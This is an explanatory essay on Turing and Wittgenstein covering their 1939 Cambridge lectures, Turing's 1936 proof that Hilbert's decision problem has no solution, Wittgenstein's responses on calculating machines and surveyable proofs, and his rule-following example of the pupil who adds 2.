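# Turing and Wittgenstein on whether machines think, understand and decide

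## Turing, Wittgenstein and their meeting in 1939

Alan Turing (1912–1954) was an English mathematician whose work in logic gave computer science its basic model of a computer. Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) was an Austrian philosopher who did most of his teaching at Cambridge and wrote chiefly on language, mathematics and the mind. Both asked what it is to calculate, follow a rule, think and understand, and both looked for the answer in what people do with signs. They distrusted talk of hidden events in the mind. They disagreed about machines. Turing expected that people would one day speak of machines as thinking without expecting to be contradicted, while Wittgenstein said in the early 1930s that the sentence "a machine thinks" seems somehow nonsensical. They argued in person over two terms in 1939, mostly about mathematics.

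### The two men and their writings

Wittgenstein grew up in a palace in Vienna, the youngest of a steel magnate's eight children. He trained in aeronautics before he turned to philosophy under Bertrand Russell at Cambridge. Big Think's *Turing and Wittgenstein* recounts that he finished his first book, the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, between spells at the front in the First World War. He then gave away his inheritance and taught in village schools, believing he had solved the main problems of philosophy. In 1929 he returned to Cambridge with doubts about whether he had. He wrote constantly through the 1930s but published almost nothing, and in 1939 the university made him a professor.

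Turing was twenty-three years younger than Wittgenstein. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, his central contribution was to treat symbolic logic as a new branch of applied mathematics, with a physical and engineering content. The catalogue of his letters, King's College Cambridge's *AMT/K/1*, records that he wrote home on 29 May 1936, as a young fellow of King's, that his main paper was ready and sent in. He also reported that the American logician Alonzo Church had just published on the same subject. Turing and his teacher Max Newman thought the two methods different enough to justify a second paper, and Turing went to Princeton, where Church worked. He was back in Cambridge by the start of 1939. When war began, he left for the codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park, and afterwards he designed electronic computers. Wittgenstein spent part of the war as a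 dispensary porter in a London hospital.

Wittgenstein first raised the question of whether machines can think, more than a decade before anyone had built an electronic computer that could store its own program.

| Date | Work | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| 1921–22 | Wittgenstein, *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* | The only philosophical book he published in his lifetime |
| 1933–35 | Wittgenstein, *Blue Book* and *Brown Book* | Notes he dictated to pupils; in print since 1958 |
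| 1936–37 | Turing, "On Computable Numbers" | The paper that introduced the Turing machine, an abstract device modelled on a person calculating by fixed rules |
| 1939 | Wittgenstein, lectures on the foundations of mathematics | Students' notes; in print since 1976 |
| 1946–48 | Wittgenstein, *Remarks on the Philosophy of Psychology* | Working remarks; in print since 1980 |
| 1948 | Turing, "Intelligent Machinery" | Report to the National Physical Laboratory |
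| 1949 | Discussion at Manchester University on the mind and the computing machine | Record of a seminar in which Turing took part |
| 1950 | Turing, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" | Article for philosophers, with the imitation game, in which an interrogator must tell a machine from a person |
| 1951 | Turing, "Can Digital Computers Think?" | BBC radio talk |
| 1952 | "Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said to Think?" | BBC radio discussion between Turing and three others |
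| 1953 | Wittgenstein, *Philosophical Investigations* | His main later work, which he began to draft in 1936 |

Several of these texts are informal. In his covering letter to Russell in *The Blue Book*, Wittgenstein explains that he dictated the notes so that his pupils could carry something home, "in their hands if not in their brains". He was still working on a separate manuscript, which he had promised Russell about two years earlier and thought he might never publish. The lecture notes are even further removed from his own writing.

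### Four terms from the later philosophy

In the *Tractatus*, Wittgenstein held that a sentence has meaning because it pictures a possible state of affairs, and that all languages share one underlying logical form. He later came to think that the meaning of a word is, for most purposes, its use in people's shared activities, and that the many uses of language share no single feature.

The term *language-game* belongs to Wittgenstein's later view. In the *Blue Book* he uses it for the simple forms of language with which a child begins to use words. In §23 of the *Investigations* he uses it more broadly, to stress that speaking is part of an activity. For example, when a customer at a café counter says "two teas", the assistant reaches for two cups and pours the tea, and the customer pays. The word "two" is used as part of these actions, and a person who had learned only its sound would not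 yet have learned the word.

Such activities rest on a *form of life*, the shared ways of acting and reacting within which words have their use. The philosopher Juliet Floyd (2016), in *Chains of Life*, quotes a late remark in which Wittgenstein lists examples: people punish certain actions, give commands, make reports, describe colours, take an interest in the feelings of others. He calls these the given, what one accepts. The word "sorry", for example, has a use among people who take offence, blame one another and forgive. Somebody with none of those reactions could say it at the right moments and still have no use for it. Floyd (2019), in *Teaching and Learning with Wittgenstein and Turing*, points out that in his earlier notes Wittgenstein equated imagining a language with imagining a culture, and that the word "culture" drops out of the drafts of the *Investigations* in 1937.

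Wittgenstein uses *grammar* more broadly than schoolbooks do, to mean the rules for using a word, which settle what it makes sense to say with it. Matthíasson (2020), in *Contradictions and falling bridges*, discusses two similar-looking sentences from the 1939 lectures: "There is no reddish-green" and "In this room there is nothing yellowish-green". A search of the room could disprove the second, but no search could disprove the first, because people have no use for the expression "reddish-green" and would not know what to look for. Wittgenstein did not think such rules were arbitrary. Red and green paint, for example, mix to a dirty colour that is hard to remember, which helps make the rule useful.

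A *criterion* is what counts, by the grammar of a word, as grounds for applying it. For example, crossing a pool unaided is a criterion for being able to swim. A swimming badge is only evidence that a child can swim, because parents have found that children with the badge usually can. Someone who watched a child cross the pool, with no hidden float or other trick, and still asked whether she could swim would show that he did not know what the word means. The distinction matters for machines because it is easy to mistake well-established evidence of thinking for part of what "thinking" means, or the reverse.

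Turing and Wittgenstein each give an *account* of thinking, understanding and deciding, which describes how these activities go and what people count as doing them, rather than a dictionary definition or a formula that sorts thinkers from non-thinkers. Wittgenstein thought the demand for a definition was a source of trouble. The *Blue Book*, in the edition of the Ludwig Wittgenstein Project, opens with the remark that questions such as "What is length?" and "What is meaning?" produce "a mental cramp", because we feel that we ought to point to something and find nothing to point to. He suggests starting with a more modest question, such as how we measure a length or what we call an explanation of a meaning. In 1950 Turing declined to define "think" and replaced the question whether machines can think with the imitation game.

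### The lectures

Cambridge offered two courses on the foundations of mathematics in the spring of 1939. Turing taught one, his first lecture course, for which he received £20. It covered axioms and logic as mathematicians understood them. Wittgenstein taught the other. He interviewed those who wanted to attend and turned some away, including the American philosopher Ernest Nagel, saying he wanted no tourists. According to Big Think, students also had to promise not to miss a class.

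The class met twice a week, for two hours, through the Lent and Easter terms. Cora Diamond later combined notes by four students, R. G. Bosanquet, Norman Malcolm, Rush Rhees and Yorick Smythies, into a single text of thirty-one lectures, *Wittgenstein's Lectures on the Foundations of Mathematics, Cambridge, 1939* (1976). Georg Henrik von Wright, who later succeeded Wittgenstein as professor, also attended, as did Stephen Toulmin, J. N. Findlay, D. A. T. Gasking and the mathematician Alister Watson, a friend of both Turing and Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein's publisher describes him sitting on a chair in the middle of the room, with some of his listeners on the floor around him. He spoke without notes and sometimes fell silent for minutes over a problem. He also put questions to the class, and much of the course was conversation.

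Wittgenstein opened by asking what right a philosopher has to talk about mathematics. He said he would deal only with puzzles that arise from everyday words such as "proof", "number" and "series", and would not correct anybody's calculations or announce "That's the result; not what Turing says it is." He promised examples that a schoolchild could follow. The lectures then covered Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic, negation and necessary truth, whether a calculation resembles an experiment, and what harm a contradiction does in a system of rules. They contain little on the mind, and Rossella Lupacchini (2026), in *Wittgenstein, Turing, and the Intelligence of Games*, notes that nobody in them names the Turing machine. The two men's views on thinking machines therefore have to come from their other writings.

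Turing spoke briefly and concretely, and he was hard to persuade. When Wittgenstein asked how many numerals he had learned to write down, Turing saw where the question was leading and replied that if he were not in that room he would say infinitely many. Wittgenstein congratulated him on having learned so much in so short a time. At another meeting, when they discussed what a calculation has in common with a physical experiment, Turing said, "In both cases one wants to see what will happen in the end." Wittgenstein accepted the similarity but denied that it made calculating a kind of experiment. They also agreed at times. When Turing remarked that in practice the question of reinterpreting rules "does not come in seriously", Wittgenstein treated this as a very important point.

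The sharpest exchange before the argument over contradictions came in the sixth lecture. One can construct a regular pentagon with ruler and compass and, much less obviously, a regular polygon with seventeen sides. Wittgenstein asked in what sense the second construction is "analogous" to the first. He answered that the mathematician who found it had given the word a new meaning, which people with a certain training would find useful. Turing objected that "we all know what 'analogous' means". Asked whether he followed, he said that he understood but did not agree that it was simply a question of giving words new meanings. Wittgenstein then told the class that Turing did not really object to anything Wittgenstein said, only to the idea of "introducing Bolshevism into mathematics", which Turing suspected lay behind it.

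That last speech is a reason to read the notes with care, because it is Wittgenstein's guess at Turing's motive. Lupacchini thinks it fits Wittgenstein's own earlier conception of mathematics better than it fits anything Turing had said. She suggests that Turing often represents the position of the *Tractatus* in these lectures, which gives Wittgenstein the chance to attack his former views. Wittgenstein certainly needed Turing there. When Turing had to miss a meeting, Wittgenstein announced that it would be "somewhat parenthetical", since there was no point in getting the others to agree to something Turing would reject.

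### The dispute over influence

In *Turing and Wittgenstein on Logic and Mathematics* (2017), Wittgenstein's biographer Ray Monk describes "profound and fundamental differences" and a "fascinating clash" between the two men, which he thinks Floyd obscures by her determination to stress what they shared. Turing held that mathematics needs logic among its foundations and worried about contradictions there, while Wittgenstein thought that mathematics has no such foundations and that the worry was an illusion. Floyd replies that the two were "teaching and learning with one another", and that Turing's ideas about humans and machines are broadly Wittgensteinian. Lupacchini takes a position between Monk's and Floyd's, looking for resonances but conceding that there is "no explicit evidence" of Wittgenstein's influence on Turing's work.

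These accounts conflict less than they seem to, since people can learn a good deal from someone they disagree with. The lecture notes mostly support Monk on how far the two men agreed in 1939, since Turing says plainly that he disagrees. Whether either man influenced the other is a separate question, and most of the evidence on it lies outside the lectures.

The first document is a letter Turing wrote from Princeton on 11 February 1937 (King's College Cambridge, *AMT/K/1/54*) about the people who were to receive reprints of "On Computable Numbers". Wittgenstein was one of them, and Floyd reports that Turing told his mother he had already sent him a copy. Floyd also says that the two men discussed the foundations of mathematics with Watson in Cambridge that summer. According to a report of Monk's lecture, Watson introduced them in 1939, but the earlier date seems more likely because Watson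 thanked both men in a 1938 paper for what he knew of Gödel's theorems.

Turing's own writing provides stronger evidence. In a 1944–45 paper on reforming mathematical notation, quoted by Floyd (2012) in *Turing and Wittgenstein*, he proposed a principle of types, a rule that sorts expressions into kinds so that some combinations do not count as meaningful. He wrote that it was "suggested by lectures of Wittgenstein" and took the blame for its shortcomings. This is explicit evidence of influence, so Lupacchini's denial is too sweeping. But the evidence concerns notation, and nothing comparable survives for Turing's writings on intelligence.

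The larger claims are conjecture, and Floyd is fairly open about this. The abstract of *Wittgenstein and Turing* calls her narrative "a Just-So story", meant as a plausible reconstruction. In one part of it, Turing knew the *Blue Book* or the *Brown Book* as a student, and the tables of commands in the latter helped him to the idea of his machines. The place and dates fit, but the evidence is circumstantial. In the other part, Turing's paper gave Wittgenstein the confidence to write in his mature style and to introduce the notion of a form of life. The dates make this harder to support, because by Floyd's own chronology the expression first appears in a manuscript of autumn 1936, some months before the letter about reprints. She has to suppose that Wittgenstein saw a draft or heard about the result before he left for Norway that August, which is merely possible.

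Her case is stronger for the remarks on machines in §§193–194 of the *Investigations*. Wittgenstein first drafted them soon after the talks of summer 1937, and the talks probably had something to do with them. But the remarks do not name Turing, and Wittgenstein had already spoken in a 1930 lecture about looking at a machine as the expression of a rule.

Wittgenstein mentioned Turing by name in a remark from 1947, §1096 of the first volume of *Remarks on the Philosophy of Psychology*. He wrote that Turing's machines "are humans who calculate" and recast the argument of Turing's 1936 paper as a game, so he knew the argument and thought it worth restating in his own terms. There is no similar sign that he engaged with Turing's 1950 paper. He told Malcolm in a letter that he had not read it, "but it is probably no leg pull". Turing never mentions Wittgenstein in the 1950 paper.

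## Calculating by rule and the limits of decision procedures

The argument that Wittgenstein recast as a game in 1947 was Turing's answer to a question from the German mathematician David Hilbert. In 1928 Hilbert asked for a *decision procedure* for logic, a mechanical method for determining whether any given formula of what is now called first-order logic is provable. First-order logic is the logic of "and", "not", "if", "all" and "some". Mathematicians can write axioms and conjectures in it, so they could in principle have used the method to find out whether a conjecture follows from a finite list of axioms. A method already existed for the part of logic without "all" and "some". It was to check whether a formula is true under every combination of truth and falsity of its parts, and Wittgenstein had set out tables for doing this in the *Tractatus*.

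One can prove that a decision procedure exists by writing it down. Floyd (2022) points out in *Revisiting the Turing Test* that proving there is none is harder, because one first has to explain in general what a mechanical method is.

### The human computer

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, based his account of computation on human "computers", as mathematical assistants who calculated by rote were then called. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, notes that businesses, governments and research establishments employed many thousands of them. An overseer supplied the method, and the computer might know little about what the results were for. In §9 of the paper, Turing asked what such a person can possibly do while computing a number.

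Turing supposed that the person writes symbols on paper divided into squares, like a child's arithmetic book. He then reduced the paper to a strip one square wide, since the second dimension is convenient but never necessary. He also supposed that there are only finitely many different symbols, because with infinitely many, some would differ too little for the person to tell them apart. In a footnote, he made this exact by treating a symbol as a patch of printer's ink in a square and measuring the difference between two symbols by how much ink must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other. An infinite set of symbols would then include pairs as close together as one likes.

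This limit hardly restricts the human computer, because a row of symbols can replace a new symbol, as rows of digits do in our numerals. But people cannot take in a long row at a glance. Turing's example is the pair 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999. To tell whether they are the same number, one has to compare them digit by digit, perhaps ticking the digits off in pencil, which takes many steps instead of one.

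Turing treated the person's "state of mind" in the same way. The state of mind explains why someone responds differently to the same symbol at different points in the work, as when a person adding a column is carrying 1 rather than 0. The number of states that matter must also be finite, because if there were infinitely many, some would be so alike that the person would confuse them. Anyone who seems to need a more complicated state can write more symbols on the paper instead.

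Turing then divided the work into operations so elementary "that it is not easy to imagine them further divided". In one step the person changes a single symbol, or looks at another square within a fixed distance, and may enter a different state of mind. The symbols in view and the current state of mind determine what the person does next, so a finite table can cover every case. Turing described a machine that does the same work, with one internal state for each of the person's states of mind.

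In §9 Turing gives a further argument that avoids referring to states of mind, which still suggest something hidden. A human computer can always stop work, go away and forget all about it, as long as he leaves a note explaining how to continue. Turing imagined someone who does only one step at a sitting, so that each note has to enable him to carry out one step and write the next note. For a person adding two long numbers, the note might read: "You are carrying 1. Add the next column to the left, write down the last digit of the sum, and leave a note of what you carry." The note and the symbols on the tape together determine how far the calculation has got, so there is no need to specify anything about the person's mind.

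This is the part of the paper closest to Wittgenstein's way of working, because it replaces an inner state with signs that anyone can read. But somebody still has to read the note and act on it, and Wittgenstein spent years asking what makes one way of acting on an instruction correct.

Turing held that his machines cover all calculation by rule, but he wrote that the arguments for this are bound to be "appeals to intuition" rather than proofs. In support, he showed that the machines can compute large classes of numbers, including π and *e*, and outlined a proof that Church's very different definition picks out the same sequences of digits. The logician Kurt Gödel later called Turing's definition of a formal system "precise and unquestionably adequate", but he thought Turing had made a mistake about the mind. According to Lupacchini, Gödel objected that the mind is constantly developing.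 He argued that people understand abstract terms more and more precisely as they use them, so the number of their distinguishable states might grow without limit, even if it is finite at every stage. That may well be true of mathematicians looking for new axioms, but it does not damage §9, which concerns a person working through a fixed set of rules with no authority to improve them.

### A machine with four states

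A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into squares, a scanner that reads one square at a time, and a finite table that determines what the machine does next. Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately forever and leaves a blank square after each digit, which a more complicated machine would use for rough work. The example machine starts in state *a* on a blank tape.

| State | Scanned square | Action | Next state |
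|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | blank | print 0, move right | *b* |
| *b* | blank | move right | *c* |
| *c* | blank | print 1, move right | *d* |
| *d* | blank | move right | *a* |

The first five steps go as follows, with a dash for a blank square that the machine has passed.

| Step | State | Square | Action | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | 1 | print 0, move right | 0 |
| 2 | *b* | 2 | move right | 0 – |
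| 3 | *c* | 3 | print 1, move right | 0 – 1 |
| 4 | *d* | 4 | move right | 0 – 1 – |
| 5 | *a* | 5 | print 0, move right | 0 – 1 – 0 |

Every square the scanner reaches is blank, so the symbols on the tape do not affect what the machine prints. Its states serve as its memory, and it prints 0 on one blank square and 1 on another only because it is in state *a* at the first and state *c* at the second.

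Turing dealt only with machines whose tables fix every move, and set aside "choice machines", which wait at certain points for someone outside to choose the next move. He wanted *circle-free* machines, his name for those that print digits for ever, like the one above. He called a machine *circular* if it prints only finitely many digits. A circular machine may stop, or it may keep moving and making rough notes without ever printing another digit.

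### One machine that does the work of all

A finite table can be written as a row of letters. Turing wrote each state as D followed by a number of As, and each symbol as D followed by a number of Cs, with D alone for a blank. The first line of the table above becomes DADDCRDAA, which breaks up into DA (state 1), D (blank), DC (print 0), R (move right) and DAA (go to state 2). Replacing each letter with a fixed digit then turns the whole machine into a whole number, which in this case has 47 digits. Since every machine has such a number, one can list all the machines in order.

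The *universal machine* has its own fixed table. If someone writes the coded table of another machine on its tape, it prints whatever the other machine would print. It keeps a record on the tape of the symbols the other machine has printed, the square it has reached and its present state. At each step the universal machine searches the coded table for the instruction that begins with the recorded state and symbol. It then writes an updated record and prints any new digit. Given the four-state machine, it starts from state 1 and a blank square, finds DADDCRDAA, prints 0, and records that the other machine is now in state 2 and one square to the right.

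Copeland stresses that engineers later turned this idea into hardware. An electronic computer that stored its instructions in the same memory as its data first ran at Manchester in June 1948. For the decision problem, it matters most that a machine's description is just another row of symbols, so a machine can work on a description of itself.

### The diagonal

Suppose somebody lists all the circle-free machines in order of their numbers and writes beside each one the digits it prints. The list might begin like this.

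| Machine | 1st digit | 2nd digit | 3rd digit | 4th digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | **0** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| Fourth (H) | 0 | 1 | 1 | **?** |

The bold digits form the diagonal. Changing each 0 to 1 and each 1 to 0 gives a new sequence that differs from the first machine's in its first digit, from the second machine's in its second digit, and so on down the list, so no machine on the list prints it. Georg Cantor had used this method in the nineteenth century to show that no list can contain all the real numbers.

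Turing expected readers to object that the recipe just given is itself a method of computing the new sequence, so a machine should be able to carry it out. He thought the quick proof was sound but might leave the reader with a feeling that "there must be something wrong". He therefore looked for the part of the recipe that no machine can carry out, using the plain diagonal, without any switching.

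Suppose a machine D decides, for any whole number, whether it is the number of a circle-free machine. One could then combine D with the universal machine to build a machine H that prints the diagonal. H uses D to test each whole number in order. When D rejects a number, H moves on to the next. When D accepts one, H simulates the machine with that number until it has the digit it needs: the first digit from the first machine that D accepts, the second digit from the second, and so on. Each stage ends, so H goes on printing digits for ever. H is therefore circle-free, and its own number must be among those D accepts.

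H is the fourth machine in the small list above. It has copied 0, 1 and 1 from the first three sequences and must now find the fourth digit of its own. To do this, it simulates itself from the start. The simulated H prints 0, 1 and 1, reaches the number of H, and begins to simulate H from the start, and so on without end. The instruction has in effect become "work out the first four digits that H prints and write down the fourth". H prints only three digits, so it is circular, although D classified it as circle-free.

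If D instead rejects H's number, H skips it, goes on to later machines and prints digits for ever, so D has rejected a circle-free machine. D gives a wrong answer either way. The universal machine can do everything else H has to do, such as counting, copying and simulating, so D must be the part that cannot exist. The class of questions "Is the machine with this number circle-free?" is therefore *undecidable*, which means that no decision procedure exists for it.

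The 1936 paper does not contain the "halting problem", which asks whether a given machine ever stops, although many accounts describe this argument as the proof that the problem has no solution. Livingston, in *Wittgenstein, Turing, and the 'Finitude' of Language*, for example, retells the argument with a test for machines that halt when they work on their own numbers. Copeland traces the halting problem's name, and apparently its first statement, to the logician Martin Davis, who printed it in 1958 and thinks he first used the term in lectures in 1952. Turing's problem and the halting problem are closely related, and neither has a solution, but H fails by running on without printing, not by failing to stop.

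### From machines to logic

Two more steps lead to Hilbert's question. In the first, Turing showed that no machine can tell, for every machine M, whether M ever prints 0. Suppose one could. For any M, we could make variants that print some other mark in place of the first 0, the first two 0s, the first three, and so on. If M prints exactly five 0s, the fifth variant prints none. A searching machine could test M and its variants in turn and print 0 as soon as it found one that never prints 0. The searching machine would never print 0 if and only if M prints infinitely many 0s, so testing the searching machine would show whether M does. The same method works for 1s, and the two results together would settle whether M is circle-free, which no machine can do in every case.

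For the second step, Turing showed how to write, for any machine M, a logical formula that is provable exactly when M prints 0 at some stage. The formula is an "if … then" statement. The first part contains M's table in logical notation and the condition that the tape starts blank, and the second part states that 0 stands on some square at some stage. If M prints 0, one can convert its moves one by one into a proof of the formula. Conversely, if the formula is provable, it is true of M, so M prints 0. A decision procedure for provability would therefore decide whether any given machine ever prints 0. No procedure can decide that, so the one Hilbert sought does not exist.

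Turing distinguished his result from Gödel's theorem of 1931. Gödel had shown that a particular system of mathematics contains statements that it can neither prove nor refute, whereas Turing showed that there is no general method of telling which formulas of first-order logic are provable. A machine can still produce all the proofs one after another, so it will eventually reach a proof of any formula that has one. But if no proof has appeared after a million years, either none exists or the search has not gone far enough, and no method can tell which in every case.

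### Wittgenstein's game

In §1096 of the first volume of *Remarks on the Philosophy of Psychology*, Wittgenstein comments that Turing's machines "are humans who calculate" and suggests expressing what Turing says in the form of games. The interesting games would be those whose rules lead a player to nonsensical instructions. The player is told "Go on in the same way" when this makes no sense, for instance because he has got into a circle.

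§1097 concerns a list of rules for writing out decimals, where F(*K*, *n*) is the *n*th digit that the *K*th rule produces. The diagonal rule tells one to write F(*n*, *n*): the first digit of the first decimal, the second digit of the second, and so on. Wittgenstein asks whether this rule could itself be on the list, and supposes that it is the 100th. The first ninety-nine digits cause no difficulty, but for the hundredth the rule tells the player to write F(100, 100), which is the digit he is supposed to be producing. The rule of the game was "Do the same as …", but here it becomes "Do the same as you are doing". A clerk told to copy one digit from each of a hundred sheets would be in this position if the hundredth sheet were the one he was writing on.

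Floyd shows how close Wittgenstein's argument is to Turing's 1936 proof. Both use the diagonal without changing its digits, and in both the trouble comes from a circular command. She argues that Wittgenstein's version is a genuine proof and that it concerns rules, not sequences of digits. If every rule on the list produced only 0s, the diagonal would also be all 0s, so as a sequence it would already be on the list. But the diagonal rule itself cannot be on the list, because it would give no instruction at its own place.

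Lupacchini reads the passage as a sketch of the whole proof that the decision problem has no solution. That seems too generous, since the passage contains no test for circle-free machines and no step from machines to formulas. Wittgenstein's contribution is to isolate the point at which H gets stuck and to describe the failure in terms that apply equally to a person. A faster machine or a cleverer clerk would get stuck at the same point, because the order specifies nothing for them to do.

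### Does a calculating machine calculate?

Even if Turing's machines are humans who calculate, it does not follow that a device made of metal calculates. During the war, in *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* (Part V, §2, in the revised edition), Wittgenstein asked, "Does a calculating machine calculate?" He imagined a calculating machine that came into existence by accident and gives the product of 25 and 20 when someone accidentally presses its keys or an animal walks over it. He replied that it is essential to mathematics that its signs "are also employed in mufti" (in civilian clothes), because their use outside mathematics makes a game with signs into mathematics.

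A tiler who multiplies 25 by 20 orders 500 tiles and expects them to cover a floor 25 tiles long and 20 wide. If nobody ever used numerals for anything like this, "500" would be a shape that follows other shapes according to a rule, much as one position in a board game follows another. Wittgenstein had made a similar point in the 1939 lectures. He says that if someone claims the sign "2" has no meaning, we should ask whether he wants to deny that we count chairs.

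The remark rules out the accidental machine, whose marks nobody uses, but it does not rule out every machine. A shop till is different because the customer pays the sum it shows and the shopkeeper uses that sum to give change. Wittgenstein requires that the signs be used, but not that whoever or whatever produces them also be the one to use them. If he did, many human computers would not count as calculating. Yet a clerk who worked through columns of figures without knowing whether they were for an insurer or an observatory was surely calculating.

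In a 1987 article, the philosopher Stuart Shanker interpreted Wittgenstein's remark about "humans who calculate" as a criticism of Turing. According to Shanker, calculating means following norms. A person who follows a rule treats it as a standard, and can appeal to it, use it to correct a slip, and accept correction from others. In his view, a machine only produces marks as its parts push one another in a fixed order. Engineers design it so that the marks fit the rules of arithmetic, and people judge whether they are right or wrong. Turing broke calculation down into steps so simple that a person can take them without thinking. Shanker objects that a person who takes such a step is still following a standard, so Turing's analysis does not reduce calculation to a mere mechanism.

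Several replies to Shanker concern what Turing was doing in 1936. Robin Gandy, Turing's former student, maintained that Turing's analysis "makes no reference whatsoever to calculating machines" and that the Turing machine is its result, a codification of what people do. This is true of the argument in §9, although the paper opens by likening a man who is computing to a machine. The logician Wilfried Sieg reads Wittgenstein's remark as a compliment, because it identifies the feature that makes Turing's analysis important for the theory of knowledge. In a passage that Floyd quotes, Sieg adds that the decision problem had to be solved "by us in a mechanical way". Hilbert's school wanted rules so definite that people could not disagree about whether someone had applied them correctly. On this account Turing's analysis does include the norms, since they were the reason for requiring symbols that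 nobody can confuse.

Floyd contends that the main issue between the two men was the foundations of mathematics, not the philosophy of mind. The context supports her, since Wittgenstein's remark about "humans who calculate" leads straight into a diagonal argument about decimals. Anyone who reads the remark as an attack on thinking machines has to explain why that argument comes next.

Proudfoot and Copeland, in *Turing, Wittgenstein and the Science of the Mind*, reject a different claim of Shanker's, that Turing believed his 1936 work to entail that the mind is a machine. They reply that the work does not entail this and that there is no reason to think Turing was confused about it. Turing's §9 supports the thesis that a Turing machine can do anything a person can do by rote. This leaves open whether everything in the mind happens by rote, and Turing's proof that some sequences cannot be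 computed by any machine helps show how the answer could be no. He later conjectured that the cortex is something like a universal machine, but this was a hypothesis about the brain and not a theorem of logic.

Proudfoot and Copeland's reading of Wittgenstein on rule-following itself is close to Shanker's. They hold that, for Wittgenstein, a computer could reproduce a competent person's behaviour exactly and still merely act in accordance with the rules. They also mention a standard example from philosophy, in which we can calculate a planet's path by rule but nobody supposes that the planet consults the rule.

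Shanker's distinction therefore still holds against these replies, but it does not undermine the paper of 1936. Turing wrote there of constructing a machine "to do the work of this computer", and the proof requires only that the machine print the same digits as the person. He put inverted commas round the words when he described a machine as "directly aware" of a symbol. The distinction does challenge the later step from a machine that does a human calculator's work to one that follows rules as a human calculator does, but the 1936 argument does not address that step.

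### Undecidable classes and single proofs

Some people have taken Turing's theorem to show that the human mind is superior to any machine. In 1950 he called this the mathematical objection (§6 of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence"). For any given machine there are questions that it will answer wrongly or fail to answer, while a person who knows how the machine works can apparently see the right answer. Turing replied that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect has no such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers themselves, and that someone who finds a question one machine can't answer correctly has outdone only that machine, since another might well answer it.

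The reply works because the theorem concerns a fixed table that must answer every question in a class without error. In a 1947 lecture Turing concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". No mathematician is infallible either. Turing still took the limits seriously, and in a 1954 article, which Floyd quotes, he wrote that such results go some way towards showing "the inadequacy of 'reason' unsupported by common sense".

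The theorem also applies only to classes of questions, since no single yes-or-no question can be undecidable. If one machine prints "yes" and another prints "no", one of them gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, is a single statement. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's language model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks. Within a week there was a version of 76,000 lines. The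 mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that his own computer checks confirmed both versions. Turing's theorem rules out a method that is certain to settle every conjecture, but people and machines may still find a proof of a particular one, and a Turing machine can check a proof that is fully written out.

A proof of this length is a harder test for Wittgenstein, who held that a mathematical proof must be *surveyable*. He explains in Part III, §1, of the *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* that such a proof must be easy to reproduce, and that people must be able to decide with certainty whether they have the same proof before them again. Floyd (2023), in *"Surveyability" in Hilbert, Wittgenstein and Turing*, starts from Felix Mühlhölzer's purely formal interpretation, in which a surveyable proof can be copied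 like a picture, whether or not anybody understands why the theorem holds. She finds the same concern in Turing's requirement that a human computer should recognise each symbol at a glance.

At one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, a person would need about sixteen years to read the 17 million lines of the longer Riemann proof and just under a month to read the shorter version. Nobody could copy the longer proof by hand and be sure they had made no mistakes. If surveyability depends on what a person can read and copy by hand, the longer proof is not surveyable. But a computer can copy the file exactly and compare two copies in moments, and if that counts as easy reproduction, both versions are surveyable.

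Wittgenstein's reasons for the demand favour the more lenient reading. He wanted to explain why people who calculate do not go on arguing about the result. In *On Certainty* (§77) he asks whether a multiplication would really be more certain if one checked it twenty times instead of twice. Floyd extends this thought to proofs that machines check. She argues that the checking has to end at some point, and repeatedly at the same result, or it is no longer what we call calculating. The Lean community's checks of the Riemann proof and Rubinstein's did end at the same result. Wittgenstein had imagined a similarly mechanical checker (Part V, §3). This person, who might otherwise be a complete imbecile, is trained to read through Russell's proofs, nodding at each correct step and shaking his head at a mistake.

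A checker can establish that the last line follows by the rules of the system, but not that it expresses the conjecture of 1859 rather than an easier statement that resembles it. Mathematicians still have to survey the definitions and the statement of the theorem themselves, and they need reasons to trust the checker. The definitions, the statement and the checker are far shorter than the proof, but a mistake in any of them could make millions of correct steps worthless.

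## What makes a way of continuing a rule correct

Turing assumed that anyone who read the human computer's note would act on it correctly. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines a learner who has had the usual training and wants to obey, but still does something nobody expected. He uses the case to ask what makes a way of continuing a rule correct.

### The pupil who adds 2

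A teacher has taught a pupil to write out the whole numbers, and then to write other series when given an order. When the order is "+2", the pupil writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. They practise up to 1000, and he passes every test. Then the teacher asks him to continue past 1000, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012 (§185).

The teacher tells the pupil to look at what he has done, but the pupil sees nothing wrong. He says he thought this was what the teacher wanted, and that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, since he accepts all of them. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally takes "+2" as other people would take an order to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and 6 up to 3000. He compares the pupil to someone who looks from the fingertip back towards the wrist when people point at a thing.

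The pupil should clearly have written 1002, but it is hard to say what makes 1002 right, and so what the pupil has missed.

Past examples alone cannot settle which continuation is correct, because any finite run of numbers fits more than one rule. The numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 fit the formula 2*n*. They also fit 2*n* + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4), because the long product is zero for each of the first four terms. The second formula makes the fifth term 34 instead of 10. Adding 10 as a fifth example would rule out this formula, but one could build another in the same way to fit all five.

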